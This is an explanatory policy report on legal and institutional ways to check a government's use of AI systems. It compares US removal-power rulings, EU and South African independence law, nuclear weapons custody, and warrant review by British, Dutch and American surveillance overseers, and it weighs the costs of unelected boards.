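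President Andrew Jackson vetoed an extension of the Second Bank's charter in 1832, and the country had a series of financial panics before Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. Roberts acknowledged that the Fed is much more powerful than either early bank, but he thought it was enough that the Fed follows the same principle, that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the majority had settled this in a few paragraphs despite its "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Sotomayor, who joined the majority in *Cook*, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent how close a modern agency must be to a founding-era one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Fed is so far the only exception to *Slaughter*'s general rule. The paper adds that the two rulings together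 suggest the Court may look for founding-era predecessors when other agencies ask for the same treatment.

### A protected board for state AI

A board that decided how the police use AI would be directing how officers enforce the law, which is executive power on almost any definition. Limiting the board to a veto would probably not make it constitutional. The majority objected to officials using the president's power against the president's wishes, and a board that refuses to countersign a search does roughly that. Limiting the board to setting rules in advance would not help either, because the Court called the FTC's power to fill in the details of broad statutes "executive through and through". A body that only inspected systems and reported to Congress would be much more likely to be upheld.

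It's hard to find a historical precedent for such a board. The first Congress did not put an independent body in charge of searches, prosecutions or soldiers. The majority pointed out that Madison proposed giving the comptroller of the Treasury, a possible precedent for an AI auditor, a term of years "unless sooner removed by the President". The dissent also cited an early commission that managed the national debt and included the chief justice and the vice president. Roberts replied that the president could have removed either of them from the commission, though not from their main office.

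Congress could not get around this by giving the job to the Federal Reserve. In a footnote in *Cook*, Roberts warned that the Court was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

Military AI would be even harder to insulate from the president, because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. Even Sotomayor wrote that *Humphrey's Executor* would not have stopped the Court from protecting the president's own role in areas such as war and foreign affairs. A protected board with power over weapons in use might therefore have been unconstitutional under the old law too.

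A badly drafted statute could leave the president with more concentrated control of federal AI systems than before. When the Court finds a removal protection unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that provision and leaves the agency in place. Suppose Congress gave a new board the access keys to every federal AI system and limited the president's power to remove its members. If a court then struck out only that limit, the president would control all the keys through a single office. Congress could guard against this by writing into the statute that the board's powers end if a court strikes down the removal protection.

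### A body inside Congress

Congress already has an inspector that the president can't dismiss. The comptroller general, who heads GAO, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) strictly limits what else Congress can assign to such an official. A 1985 law on the budget deficit required the comptroller general to work out spending cuts, which the president then had to carry out. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that this was executive work, and that Congress may not give executive work to someone it can remove. A fallback procedure, which Congress had written into the law in case of such a ruling, then took effect.

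*INS v. Chadha* (1983) rules out a congressional veto as well. Many statutes had let one chamber cancel an executive decision by its own vote. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill and sending it to the president. A congressional committee therefore can't have the power to approve or refuse each new use of AI. Congress could require an agency to report a new use and wait 60 days before starting it. That would give legislators time to pass a law against the use, but they would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

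So a congressional body can inspect, but it needs access to records. GAO can sue for them, but its statute bars it from suing over activities the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In 2002, a judge dismissed GAO's suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force because GAO had not suffered the kind of injury courts require. A new statute could give an AI inspector a direct copy of the logs, so it would not have to ask for them. That would probably be lawful for tax and benefit systems, but a president would likely resist it for classified ones.

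There is also some doubt about which bodies belong to Congress. Shira Perlmutter, the register of copyrights, works in the Library of Congress, whose head the president appoints. Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) reported on 30 June that the Court had let her stay in office during her lawsuit. The order did not settle the merits. A final ruling could show how far Congress can go in placing an office inside its own institutions while still having the president appoint the person in charge.

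### Judges who authorize uses

Federal judges have life tenure and a salary that Congress cannot cut, and *Slaughter* affects neither protection. Congress could bar an agency from searching the whole population's records unless a judge first approved the purpose, the databases and the people whose names the search could return. Judges have always issued warrants after hearing only from the government, and a special court already approves some foreign intelligence surveillance. The next section covers how well such judges perform.

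The Constitution limits judges to judicial work. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court let a panel of judges appoint a special prosecutor but stressed that judges may not supervise an ongoing investigation. A judge could thus approve or reject a defined search by a police AI system, but would have a much weaker constitutional basis for managing the system from day to day, adjusting its instructions and deciding what it should look for.

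Judicial approval is also a weaker check outside ordinary law enforcement. In 1972 the Court required warrants for surveillance of domestic groups that the government considered a security threat, but left open the rule for foreign powers and their agents. Judges have been even less willing to review military force. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit over the reported decision to target Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen, partly on the ground that the Constitution leaves such questions to the elected branches. A law under which judges approved an AI system's targets would face the same reluctance, and the president's objection that commanders can't wait for approval.

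Congress might instead create a specialized court whose judges serve fixed terms. They could build up technical knowledge, and *Slaughter* left open whether Congress may protect judges of this kind. But if the court's main job were to approve what the executive wants to do, the justices might regard it as an agency despite its name.

### Laws, money and contracts

An ordinary statute is the most conventional way to limit a president and has the firmest legal basis. The Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces, though Congress can't appoint a rival commander. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, for example, makes it a crime to use the army for domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution allows it. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court struck down President Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills because Congress had not authorized it. A law against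 using AI to rank citizens by their politics would limit every president until Congress repealed it, without requiring a new agency.

Congress can also bar an agency from spending money on any AI system that lacks a tamper-resistant log or lets one person start a search of everyone's records. Such rules shape a system before anyone uses it, and they apply no matter which company sells it. Congress can attach similar conditions to the grants that help local police buy equipment, although states may turn down the money.

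However, a spending ban works only if it is enforced. In 2014 the Obama administration released five Taliban detainees from Guantánamo in exchange for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American soldier. Congress had barred the Pentagon from spending money on such transfers without 30 days' notice, which the administration did not give. GAO concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law. The administration argued that applying the notice rule in this case would have interfered with the president's constitutional duties, and no court resolved the disagreement. A president who used a forbidden AI system in an emergency could make the same argument.

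Individuals often can't enforce spending rules either, because they have to show an injury, and they can't do that if they don't know they were secretly searched. Congress could make enforcement easier by requiring agencies to notify people after an investigation ends and by setting a fixed amount of damages for illegal searches.

The president can veto any of these laws, which is the political difficulty Gorsuch described, so they have the best chance of passing as part of a bill the president needs.

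### A private self-regulatory organization

The last American route avoids federal officers by using a self-regulatory organization, a private industry body that makes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. The best known is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers. Brokerage firms have to join it to do most kinds of business with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals from its decisions.

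People proposed similar bodies for AI in 2026, and one plan had the Treasury's backing before it reportedly stalled. These bodies could test AI models, set security standards and discipline member companies that ignored them, but they would not control the government's use of AI, such as how the police used an approved model.

Such a body might limit the government indirectly by forbidding its members to supply systems for certain uses. That would turn Anthropic's two contract limits into an industry rule, so the Pentagon could not switch to another American supplier. It would also strengthen the complaint that unelected executives were running military policy, because a whole industry would be refusing. Competitors who agree not to sell to a customer can also break antitrust law, unless Congress exempts them.

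The constitutional rules on private power further weaken this route. Since the 1930s the Supreme Court has allowed private bodies to help regulate an industry only if a government agency keeps the final say. In 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it upheld a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy because the company only advised the agency in charge. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC could review the decision.

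An AI organization would therefore need a real supervisor, and after *Slaughter* the president could dismiss that supervisor's leaders. The SEC can add to or delete FINRA's rules. If an AI supervisor had the same power, the president's appointees could delete any rule that got in the government's way. An organization independent enough to refuse the president would probably have too little supervision to be constitutional.

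*Slaughter* concerns only the federal government. Most American police work for states and cities, and each state's constitution determines how far its governor controls other officials. Many states already elect their attorney general separately from the governor. A state could set up a protected board for its own police AI, and Congress could use the results to help judge whether the idea works.

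### Europe, where the law can require independence

European Union law starts from nearly the opposite position on personal data. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to check compliance with data protection rules. In a 2010 case against Germany, C-518/07, the EU Court of Justice explained what independence means. German state governments oversaw the authorities that supervised companies' use of data, and could direct those authorities or cancel their decisions.

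Germany made an argument similar to Roberts's, that democracy requires officials to answer to a government that answers to parliament. The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that an authority can be democratic without taking orders from ministers, because parliament can write its mandate, appoint its leaders and demand reports, and courts can review its decisions. The Commission, which brought the case, had to show only a risk of political influence, not actual interference by a minister, because officials might adjust their decisions in advance to please the government.

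The Court of Justice also recognized that a government might treat a company leniently because it is the company's business partner or wants access to the company's databases for taxation or law enforcement. State AI raises a similar worry, since agencies now buy both their models and much of their data from private firms.

Later rulings applied the principle to the removal of officials and to police access to data. In 2014 the court held that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early as part of a reorganization. In a 2021 case from Estonia, it held that a public prosecutor who directs an investigation can't also authorize access to people's phone location and traffic data, because whoever authorizes it must be independent of the investigation.

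The EU's AI Act builds a similar check into one police use of AI. It generally bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use under an exception in advance. In an emergency the police may start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours, and if refused they must stop and delete the results. That authority can veto a search but cannot order one, and *Slaughter* would make it hard for Congress to give the same veto to a protected federal agency.

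The AI Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many other police tools, but a 2026 amendment postponed those duties to December 2027. The act's exemption for systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes is a bigger gap, and it is permanent. The EU treaties also leave national security to the member states. The Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that EU law still applies when a government orders phone companies to hand data to intelligence agencies. Once an agency holds the data and analyzes it with its own AI, mostly national law applies.

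### South Africa's protected institutions

Chapter 9 of South Africa's 1996 constitution protects the independence of several state bodies, including the auditor-general, the electoral commission, the human rights commission and the public protector, who investigates misconduct in government. These bodies are subject only to the constitution and the law, though they report to the National Assembly. No part of the state may interfere with them, and other state bodies must help to protect them. Removing the public protector or the auditor-general requires a two-thirds vote of the National Assembly, and the only permitted grounds are misconduct, incapacity and incompetence.

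In 2014 South Africa's public protector, Thuli Madonsela, found that President Jacob Zuma had benefited from public money spent on his private home at Nkandla, and told him to repay part of it. He didn't, and the National Assembly backed him. In 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled unanimously that her instructions were binding unless a court set them aside, and that both Zuma and the Assembly had violated the constitution. Zuma then repaid about 7.8 million rand. Madonsela needed the court to make him pay, but the court had a clear constitutional rule to apply.

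South African judges have also required independence for bodies that the constitution does not mention. Parliament abolished an elite anti-corruption unit that had investigated Zuma and other politicians, and replaced it with a police unit under more political control. In 2011 the Constitutional Court held, by five votes to four, that the state must maintain an anti-corruption unit with adequate independence, and that the new unit was not independent enough. In 2021 the same court found that the country's surveillance law did too little to ensure that the judge who approved wiretaps was independent. It also stopped the state's bulk interception of communications because no statute had authorized it.

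These rulings suggest that a South African court might accept, or even demand, an independent check on searches by state AI. But the constitution makes the president commander in chief. It also provides for a civilian inspector who can monitor the intelligence services but does not run them. The president appoints the inspector with the approval of two-thirds of the Assembly.

Strong protection also covers officials who do the job badly. Madonsela's successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, lost a series of court cases in which judges found her reports unlawful or her conduct improper. The Assembly removed her in September 2023, about a month before her seven-year term was due to end.

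## Outside control of nuclear weapons and secret surveillance

South Africa's public protector challenged a president over public spending on his house. Few governments have let an outsider restrain them on weapons or spying, where the stakes are closer to those of state AI. In the best-documented exceptions, a civilian commission held American nuclear weapons for several years after the Second World War, and judges and review boards now approve secret surveillance in several democracies.

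### The civilian commission that held the bombs

In 1946 Congress put the atomic stockpile under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian body with five members. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, so legally the AEC was about as well insulated as the Federal Trade Commission. The AEC could refuse a general's request for weapons, but the same act let the president order it to deliver them to the armed forces whenever he thought national defense required it.

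The AEC's custody still mattered because early bombs could not produce a nuclear explosion without a core, which crews kept apart from the casing and inserted shortly before use. When the Air Force began to store casings at overseas bases in 1950, the AEC kept the cores.

In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the military asked President Truman to transfer custody of nuclear weapons from civilians to the armed forces. Commanders wanted to train with the weapons and feared that splitting responsibility between two organizations would cause delays in a war. Truman refused. Defense Secretary James Forrestal wrote in his diary that Truman did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Truman was guarding against his own subordinates, and civilian custody ensured that the decision remained his.

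The arrangement broke down during the Korean War. In April 1951, Truman ordered the AEC to hand nine cores to the Air Force. President Eisenhower transferred many more, and by the end of the 1950s the armed forces held most of the stockpile. By then, bombers and missiles had to be ready within minutes. Engineers had also begun to seal the core inside the weapon, so civilians had no separate part to keep.

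No president had to dismiss a commissioner for this to happen. An agency that moved an AI system outside a board's authority could likewise say truthfully that the change made the system faster and more reliable.

### Codes and pairs of officers

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a legal right to full information about nuclear weapons but could not give orders about them. In December 1960 its members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with only one young American sentry to prevent an unauthorized takeoff. Agnew and engineers at another laboratory, Sandia, worked on an electronic lock, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. Inspection alone led to this change, probably because the inspectors brought someone who understood the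 weapons and because the president wanted the same thing they did.

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters a code. Higher headquarters holds the code and sends it with the order to fire. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. A thief, an ally or a rebellious crew can therefore have the bomb without being able to use it.

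Code locks on nuclear weapons work only if the people who operate them want them to work. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that in the 1970s the Air Force had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force later denied this. Until the 1990s, American missile submarines could fire without any code from outside, because the Navy feared that an enemy would cut their communications.

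The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls, and requires each person to know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman launch center, two officers check the order against sealed codes. They then turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a crew at another site must do the same before the missiles fire.

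All these measures restrain people below the president. To order a launch, the president proves his or her identity with codes on a card, and military staff send the order to the crews. The order does not need approval from the defense secretary, Congress or the courts. The officers check that it is authentic but do not judge whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force forced him out.

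In August 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check any unusual order from the White House with him first. He had no legal power to require this, so it would have worked only if the commanders had chosen to obey. Members of Congress have since proposed bills to require a declaration of war before a president may use nuclear weapons first, but none has passed, which leaves in place the concentration of power that Dahl complained about.

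Whether a code lock on a state AI system restrains the incumbent depends on who holds the codes. It does if an outside body must release a code before the system can search everyone's records. If the president's own staff hold the code, the lock stops a rogue police unit but also makes the system a more dependable tool for the president.

### The British double lock

British surveillance law gives outsiders something that American nuclear command never has, a veto over the elected leader's own ministers. Suppose MI5, the domestic security service, wants to listen to someone's phone calls:

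1. MI5 writes an application that identifies the target and explains what it hopes to learn.
2. A minister decides whether the interception is necessary and proportionate, meaning that the likely benefit justifies the intrusion.
3. A judicial commissioner reviews the minister's decision by the standards a court would use. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the chief commissioner to look again. If the chief also refuses, MI5 gets no warrant.
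4. Inspectors from the commissioners' office later check how MI5 used the warrant.

In an emergency the minister can issue the warrant alone, but a commissioner must review it within three working days. If the commissioner refuses to approve it, the surveillance ends, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) supports the commissioners. In 2024 the commissioners refused 13 of the roughly 7,200 requests that needed their approval, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Eight of the refusals concerned hacking into phones and computers. They approved all but one of the 3,059 ordinary interception warrants and every warrant for bulk interception. In 93 cases they asked for more information and approved most of those after the agency explained or revised its request.

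The prime minister appoints the commissioners for three-year terms on the recommendation of senior judges and a minister, and removing one normally takes a vote in both houses of Parliament. Their funding is less secure. The home secretary, who signs MI5's warrants, gave the office £15.31 million for 2025–26, about 4% less than the year before. IPCO warned that more cuts would probably force changes, possibly including fewer or shallower inspections. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to show the chief commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner did not get them until September 2024.

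### The Dutch review board

In the Netherlands, a technical expert sits on the board that reviews secret surveillance. After a minister approves a wiretap or a hack, the request goes to this board, the TIB, which has two members from the judiciary and one technologist. They check that the paperwork is complete, that the operation is necessary, proportionate and as narrowly targeted as possible, and that no less intrusive method would do. If they find the minister's permission unlawful, the intelligence service may not go ahead. Permission usually lasts three months, so the board reviews long operations repeatedly.

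The TIB decided 4,615 requests in 2025 and rejected 206, or 4.5%, up from 3.6% the year before. It rejected some for carelessness, such as leaving out a required fact. In more than half of the rejections, the board found that the service had not shown that the intrusion was proportionate. The services often wanted to monitor people who posed no threat themselves but might have information about someone who did. In nearly 70% of the rejected cases, the services got approval after amending the request, often by narrowing it. They dropped the remaining 60 requests or had them refused again.

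In July 2024, a temporary law changed some of these controls for investigations of countries that run offensive hacking programs, whose hackers can switch servers faster than a board can review a new request. For some powers, the TIB no longer has to approve each use beforehand. CTIVD, a separate committee that had mostly inspected the services and reported on them, can now issue binding decisions during and after an operation. The law also dropped the narrow-targeting requirement for early exploration of internet cables, and the services explored more data streams in 2025 than before.

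Ministers also gained a right to appeal TIB decisions under the temporary law. The defense minister used it once in 2025 and won, because the board had misunderstood the operation's scope and how the service would reduce the data. Board members now write longer decisions that can withstand an appeal, which takes time from a staff of 17. The law applied to only 1.5% of requests that year, too few to tell whether stopping an operation midway protects people as well as refusing it at the start. The government plans to merge the two bodies in a revision of the law expected in 2028.

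### The American surveillance court

The chief justice selects the 11 federal trial judges who make up the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. For an ordinary order, the attorney general must approve the application, and a judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The judge usually hears only from the government. The government has to submit a draft application at least a week ahead, and often revises or withdraws it after the judge raises concerns.

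The share of surveillance requests that the court changes or refuses depends on whether one counts final applications or drafts. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) counts final applications, and reports that the court approved all 250 requests for electronic surveillance in 2025 but changed eight of them (3%). The courts' own administrators count drafts, including those for physical searches. Of 257 drafts, judges granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, which means they changed or refused 39%.

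Under Section 702, the law on foreigners' communications, the court instead reviews each year the government's rules for choosing targets and searching the results. It never approves individual targets, of whom there were about 350,000 in 2025. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the court's approval from March keeps the program running for up to a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reported that Congress was still arguing on 4 December about whether to restore the law and whether to require warrants for searches of Americans' messages.

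### What a high approval rate means

| Reviewer and year | Requests | Refused outright | What the refusal count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| British commissioners, 2024 | About 7,200 | 13 (0.2%) | 93 requests for more information |
| Dutch TIB, 2025 | 4,615 | 206 (4.5%) | Later approval of nearly 70% in amended form |
| US court, individual orders, 2025 | 257 | 3 (1.2%) | 82 modified, 15 denied in part |

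Procedure may explain much of why the Dutch board looks more than 20 times as strict as the British commissioners. A British commissioner can ask about missing information in an application, while the Dutch board formally rejects many incomplete requests and the service files again.

A low refusal rate could mean that the reviewer defers to the agency or that the agency prepares its requests carefully, and the rate alone doesn't show which. In a hypothetical case, an agency drafts 1,000 requests, 100 of them unlawful. If the reviewer is strict, the agency's lawyers might withdraw 90 of the unlawful ones before review, and the reviewer might catch nine of the remaining ten. If the reviewer is lax, the agency might send everything, and the reviewer might catch ten of the 100. The refusal rate is about 1% in both cases, but one unlawful operation goes ahead under the strict reviewer and 90 go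 ahead under the lax one.

Changes to requests are better evidence of real scrutiny, since a reviewer who approved requests without examining them would not cause many. By that standard, the American judges and the Dutch board clearly scrutinize requests to some extent. The best test would be to have a second reviewer decide a random sample of old requests without knowing the first decision, but the published statistics include no such test.

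The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected only 21 applications in the roughly 40 years before 2017, which gave it a reputation as a "rubber stamp", according to The Washington Times (2018). The best-known criticism of the court concerns four orders it approved in 2016 and 2017 to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, and the department conceded that at least two of the orders were invalid. The judges had relied on what the FBI told them, and nobody represented Page.

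These figures don't show whether a reviewer would stop a minister who wanted to spy on a rival. Such requests would be rare, and the minister would describe the rival as a security risk.

### One correction and one failure

The American court has forced the government to change course at least once in a way that outsiders can trace. In 2018, after taking advice from outside lawyers it had appointed, it rejected the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data, which let agents look up Americans without writing down why. The government appealed, but the appeals court upheld the decision because the FBI was not keeping the records the law required, as Lawfare recounts. In 2019 the FBI agreed to record searches for Americans and to write down a reason before reading the contents. Congress put stricter versions of these rules into law in 2024.

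Later in 2024 Justice Department officials discovered an FBI software tool called the "Advanced Filter Function". An agent could pick a case file from a drop-down menu and then read the messages of particular people in contact with foreign targets, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The department concluded that each selection was a new search of the raw data. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, says nobody counted or tracked searches for Americans made this way. If so, the official count of searches for Americans, which fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, may have missed some.

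The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, gives a milder account, in which the FBI had thought of the menu as a way to narrow the results of an existing search, and the department decided only later to treat it as a set of new searches. On that view, nobody set out to evade the law. Still, the judges had approved written rules while agents used a tool that did not comply with them. Auditors inside the executive branch noticed, and the FBI then switched the tool off.

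The problem had come back by March 2026. The court objected to filter tools at agencies with access to the raw data and told them to re-engineer the tools, according to The American Prospect (2026), but it approved another year of surveillance. In a letter to other senators, Wyden (2026) wrote that the court's secret opinion "describes serious abuses". The government's deadline for publishing the opinion passed in September. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) argues that the delay is illegal. The opinion was still secret in early December, so Congress was debating the program while the public could not read what the court had found wrong with it.

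In a criminal case where the defendant could challenge the evidence, a federal trial judge went further than the secret court and held that the government generally needs a warrant to search this data for an American. It was the first court to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, and the case is on appeal. Most people whose messages the government searches are never tried, so they don't get the chance to challenge the evidence.

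### What would work for state AI

Review before use carries over best to state AI systems. In Britain and the Netherlands, outsiders have held a veto over secret operations for years without taking command of them and without obviously paralyzing the intelligence services. The Dutch TIB decides about 96% of its cases within a week of the minister's approval, and a week's delay is acceptable for a planned search of the whole population's tax records. Prior review also gives an agency's lawyers a reason to drop the worst requests before anyone outside sees them.

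Technical access is just as important. In 2025 the Dutch military service asked for permission to hack a target but did not describe certain technical risks. The TIB knew about those risks from its own work and rejected the request. A panel of lawyers would probably have missed the omission. Even with a technologist, though, the board misread how an operation would handle its data and lost on appeal. Reviewers of AI would need to run the system themselves, because a written description of a search tool may be as misleading as the description of the FBI's filter.

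IPCO has begun to adapt and now has a framework for identifying AI that falls within its oversight, including AI features in ordinary commercial software as well as systems built for spying. A panel of outside technologists advises the commissioners and joins inspections at agencies such as MI5 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. IPCO has said it will not hand its own decisions to AI.

Reviewers also need clearances and secure offices, or the agency can say that they are not allowed to see the evidence. The TIB has its own room for state secrets and attaches a classified annex to its annual report for a parliamentary committee. But the reviewers' posts also have to be filled, and the US privacy board that inspects Section 702 still has no quorum.

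All these surveillance systems have an exception for emergencies, but governments use it at very different rates. In 2024 about 19% of British warrants for targeted hacking were urgent. In the Netherlands a service may use the urgent procedure only if it has to act within seven days of learning of the need. Dutch services used it in 2.9% of cases in 2025, down from 5.7% in 2023. If the TIB later finds the operation unlawful, the service must destroy everything it collected. The penalty for falsely claiming an emergency is much weaker. The board found four such claims in 2025 and only recorded them.

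For AI, even a short emergency period may be too long. A British minister who issues an urgent warrant on a Friday may not hear from a commissioner until the following Wednesday. If Yoon had used AI to track down legislators on the night he declared martial law, an order the next week to delete the results would have come too late. The EU's 24-hour limit for urgent facial recognition has the same weakness. An emergency rule for such systems would have to limit what the government may do before review, as well as how long it may wait.

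### Machine speed and thousands of purposes

The surveillance reviewers can read each request because people write the requests. The TIB handles fewer than 100 a week. An AI system that ran a million queries a day would match the board's yearly caseload in under seven minutes. Human reviewers could check a sample afterward, but they could not approve each query first. If a second AI approved the queries for them, the result would depend on whoever controlled that AI.

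Nuclear weapons avoid this problem because a government may never use one, so a slow and elaborate check interferes little with daily work. They are also physical objects that soldiers can count and guard, whereas an agency can copy a model's weights, and securing one copy does not secure the others. The two-person rule would also be hard to apply to AI. Two copies of one model could each have to approve an order, but they would probably make the same mistakes and obey the same hidden instruction, which a second officer is supposed to prevent.

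The variety of uses is an even bigger problem for reviewers than the speed. A warrant covers a particular target or a defined operation, for a set period and a stated reason, so a reviewer can weigh the intrusion against its aim. A police force might use a general-purpose model to summarize interviews, translate a threat and rank protesters on the same day. Approving the model as a whole would do almost nothing to establish whether the ranking was lawful.

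Section 702 is the nearest precedent for oversight on that scale, since one yearly approval covers hundreds of thousands of targets, but that oversight missed the filter tools. An AI agent that writes its own database queries could create the equivalent of a new filter with every task, without any engineer deciding to build one. A yearly review of written procedures would miss most of these filters unless the database itself rejected any query that lacked an approved purpose and a recorded reason.

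## The costs and dangers of unelected control

Surveillance reviewers can block a search, but voters can't dismiss them for blocking a justified search or approving an unjustified one. The harm from this lack of accountability grows with an unelected body's power. Central banks and security services have much more power than warrant reviewers, and historians and legislators have documented these institutions' mistakes in detail.

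### The Federal Reserve in 2021 and 2022

In August 2020 the Federal Reserve changed how it pursued its 2% inflation target. After a long period of inflation below 2%, it would aim for slightly more than 2% for a while, so that people would keep expecting about 2% on average. The new approach suited the 2010s, when inflation was low and interest rates could hardly fall further. A few months after the Fed adopted it, prices began to climb as economies reopened after the pandemic.

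Fed officials believed until the end of 2021 that inflation would subside fairly quickly without a sharp rise in interest rates. Powell (2025) said in *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review* that most other central banks and private forecasters had thought the same. The Fed kept its main rate near zero until March 2022, then raised it by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months. Inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022, the highest in four decades.

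Critics object to both the mistake and the lack of consequences for it. In *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*, Katz and Miran (2024) point out that no Fed leader resigned or lost a job over it, although two had resigned in 2021 over their personal trading. They want presidents to be able to dismiss Fed governors at will, with stronger regional Reserve Banks as a counterweight. Miran joined the Fed's board in September 2025, while on leave from his job as chief White House economist.

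Politicians had one chance to penalize Powell for inflation, when he needed Senate confirmation for a second term as chair of the Federal Reserve. In May 2022, with inflation above 8%, the Senate confirmed him by 80 votes to 19. Voters angry about prices could punish only the politicians. In 2024 the president's party lost the election, and inflation was among voters' main complaints.

None of this shows that elected leaders would have set interest rates better. Inflation that same year was far higher in Turkey, where the president was dictating policy. American inflation later fell without the jump in unemployment that earlier efforts to reduce it had caused. In July 2026, however, the new chair, Kevin Warsh, was still promising to bring inflation down, according to *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (Rugaber, 2026).

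The Fed also reviewed its own strategy. In 2025 it dropped its plan to overshoot the 2% inflation target, a change two former Fed economists had urged a year earlier, as Brookings' *The Fed does listen* recounts. But Fed officials chose the scope of the review, and the target itself was not a focus, according to the Federal Reserve's *2025 Review*. Outsiders could at least see the inflation, whereas an AI board's mistakes could stay secret.

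### Drift and capture

An insulated body can also go beyond the job legislators gave it. Katz and Miran criticize the Fed for buying mortgage bonds, which helped home buyers more than other borrowers. In October 2020, shortly before an election, Powell urged Congress to spend generously on pandemic relief while the parties were fighting over rival plans. The Fed also drew up principles on climate risk for the banks it supervises.

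Congress caused some of this drift by giving the Fed so many jobs. Powell said in 2023 that the Fed would not become a "climate policymaker", and its officials defended the climate principles as ordinary risk management. In January 2025, three days before President Trump returned to office, the Fed left an international climate network of central banks, saying the network's work had moved outside the Fed's mandate. It withdrew the principles later that year. Drift can therefore reverse, but the timing suggests that the election contributed.

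A board for state AI would have more room to drift from its mandate, because general-purpose AI affects almost every policy. Suppose legislators tell the board to refuse searches that do more harm than good. Members who think immigration law is too harsh could refuse searches for visa overstays, approve similar ones for tax fraud, and describe both decisions as weighing harms. A party that had won an election on immigration would then be unable to carry out its policy, even though no one had repealed a law.

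Capture is most likely where the people being supervised also supply the expertise. By law, a third of the directors of the Fed's 12 regional banks come from private banks that belong to the system. Katz and Miran count 41% from the financial sector as a whole. The chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised his bank. The San Francisco Fed reportedly avoided removing him in late 2022 for fear of alarming markets, and his bank collapsed the following March. These links don't establish that bankers controlled their supervisors, since directors don't supervise particular banks and those from member banks have no vote on who runs a regional bank.

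A profession can also capture a body when everyone qualified to serve on it shares the same blind spots. If nearly every forecaster expects inflation to fade, replacing one with another changes little. Halaschak (2026) reports in *Academics and CEOs dominate Fed advisory boards* that the task forces Warsh's Fed set up in 2026 are made up mostly of academics and chief executives.

The pool of experts on state AI is smaller still. Most people who can examine the inside of an advanced model work for the few companies that build them, and most people who know how intelligence agencies use data have worked for one. A board's technologist might hope to return to either kind of employer, and protecting the board from ministers does not remove that incentive. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) conclude in *The independence of regulatory authorities* that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient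 for actual independence from a regulated industry.

### Do independent regulators make better decisions?

These drawbacks would be easier to accept if insulation led to better decisions. In *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, Koop and Hanretty (2018) tested this on competition authorities in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014. These authorities police mergers and price-fixing.

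They scored each authority's statute on 18 features of independence, such as terms of office and rules on dismissal, and on 11 features of accountability to politicians, such as a duty to send parliament an annual report. To measure quality, they used one-to-five star ratings from *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication. Its staff survey lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities, and combine the answers with their own research. The ratings measure how well an authority investigates and reasons, not whether markets became more competitive.

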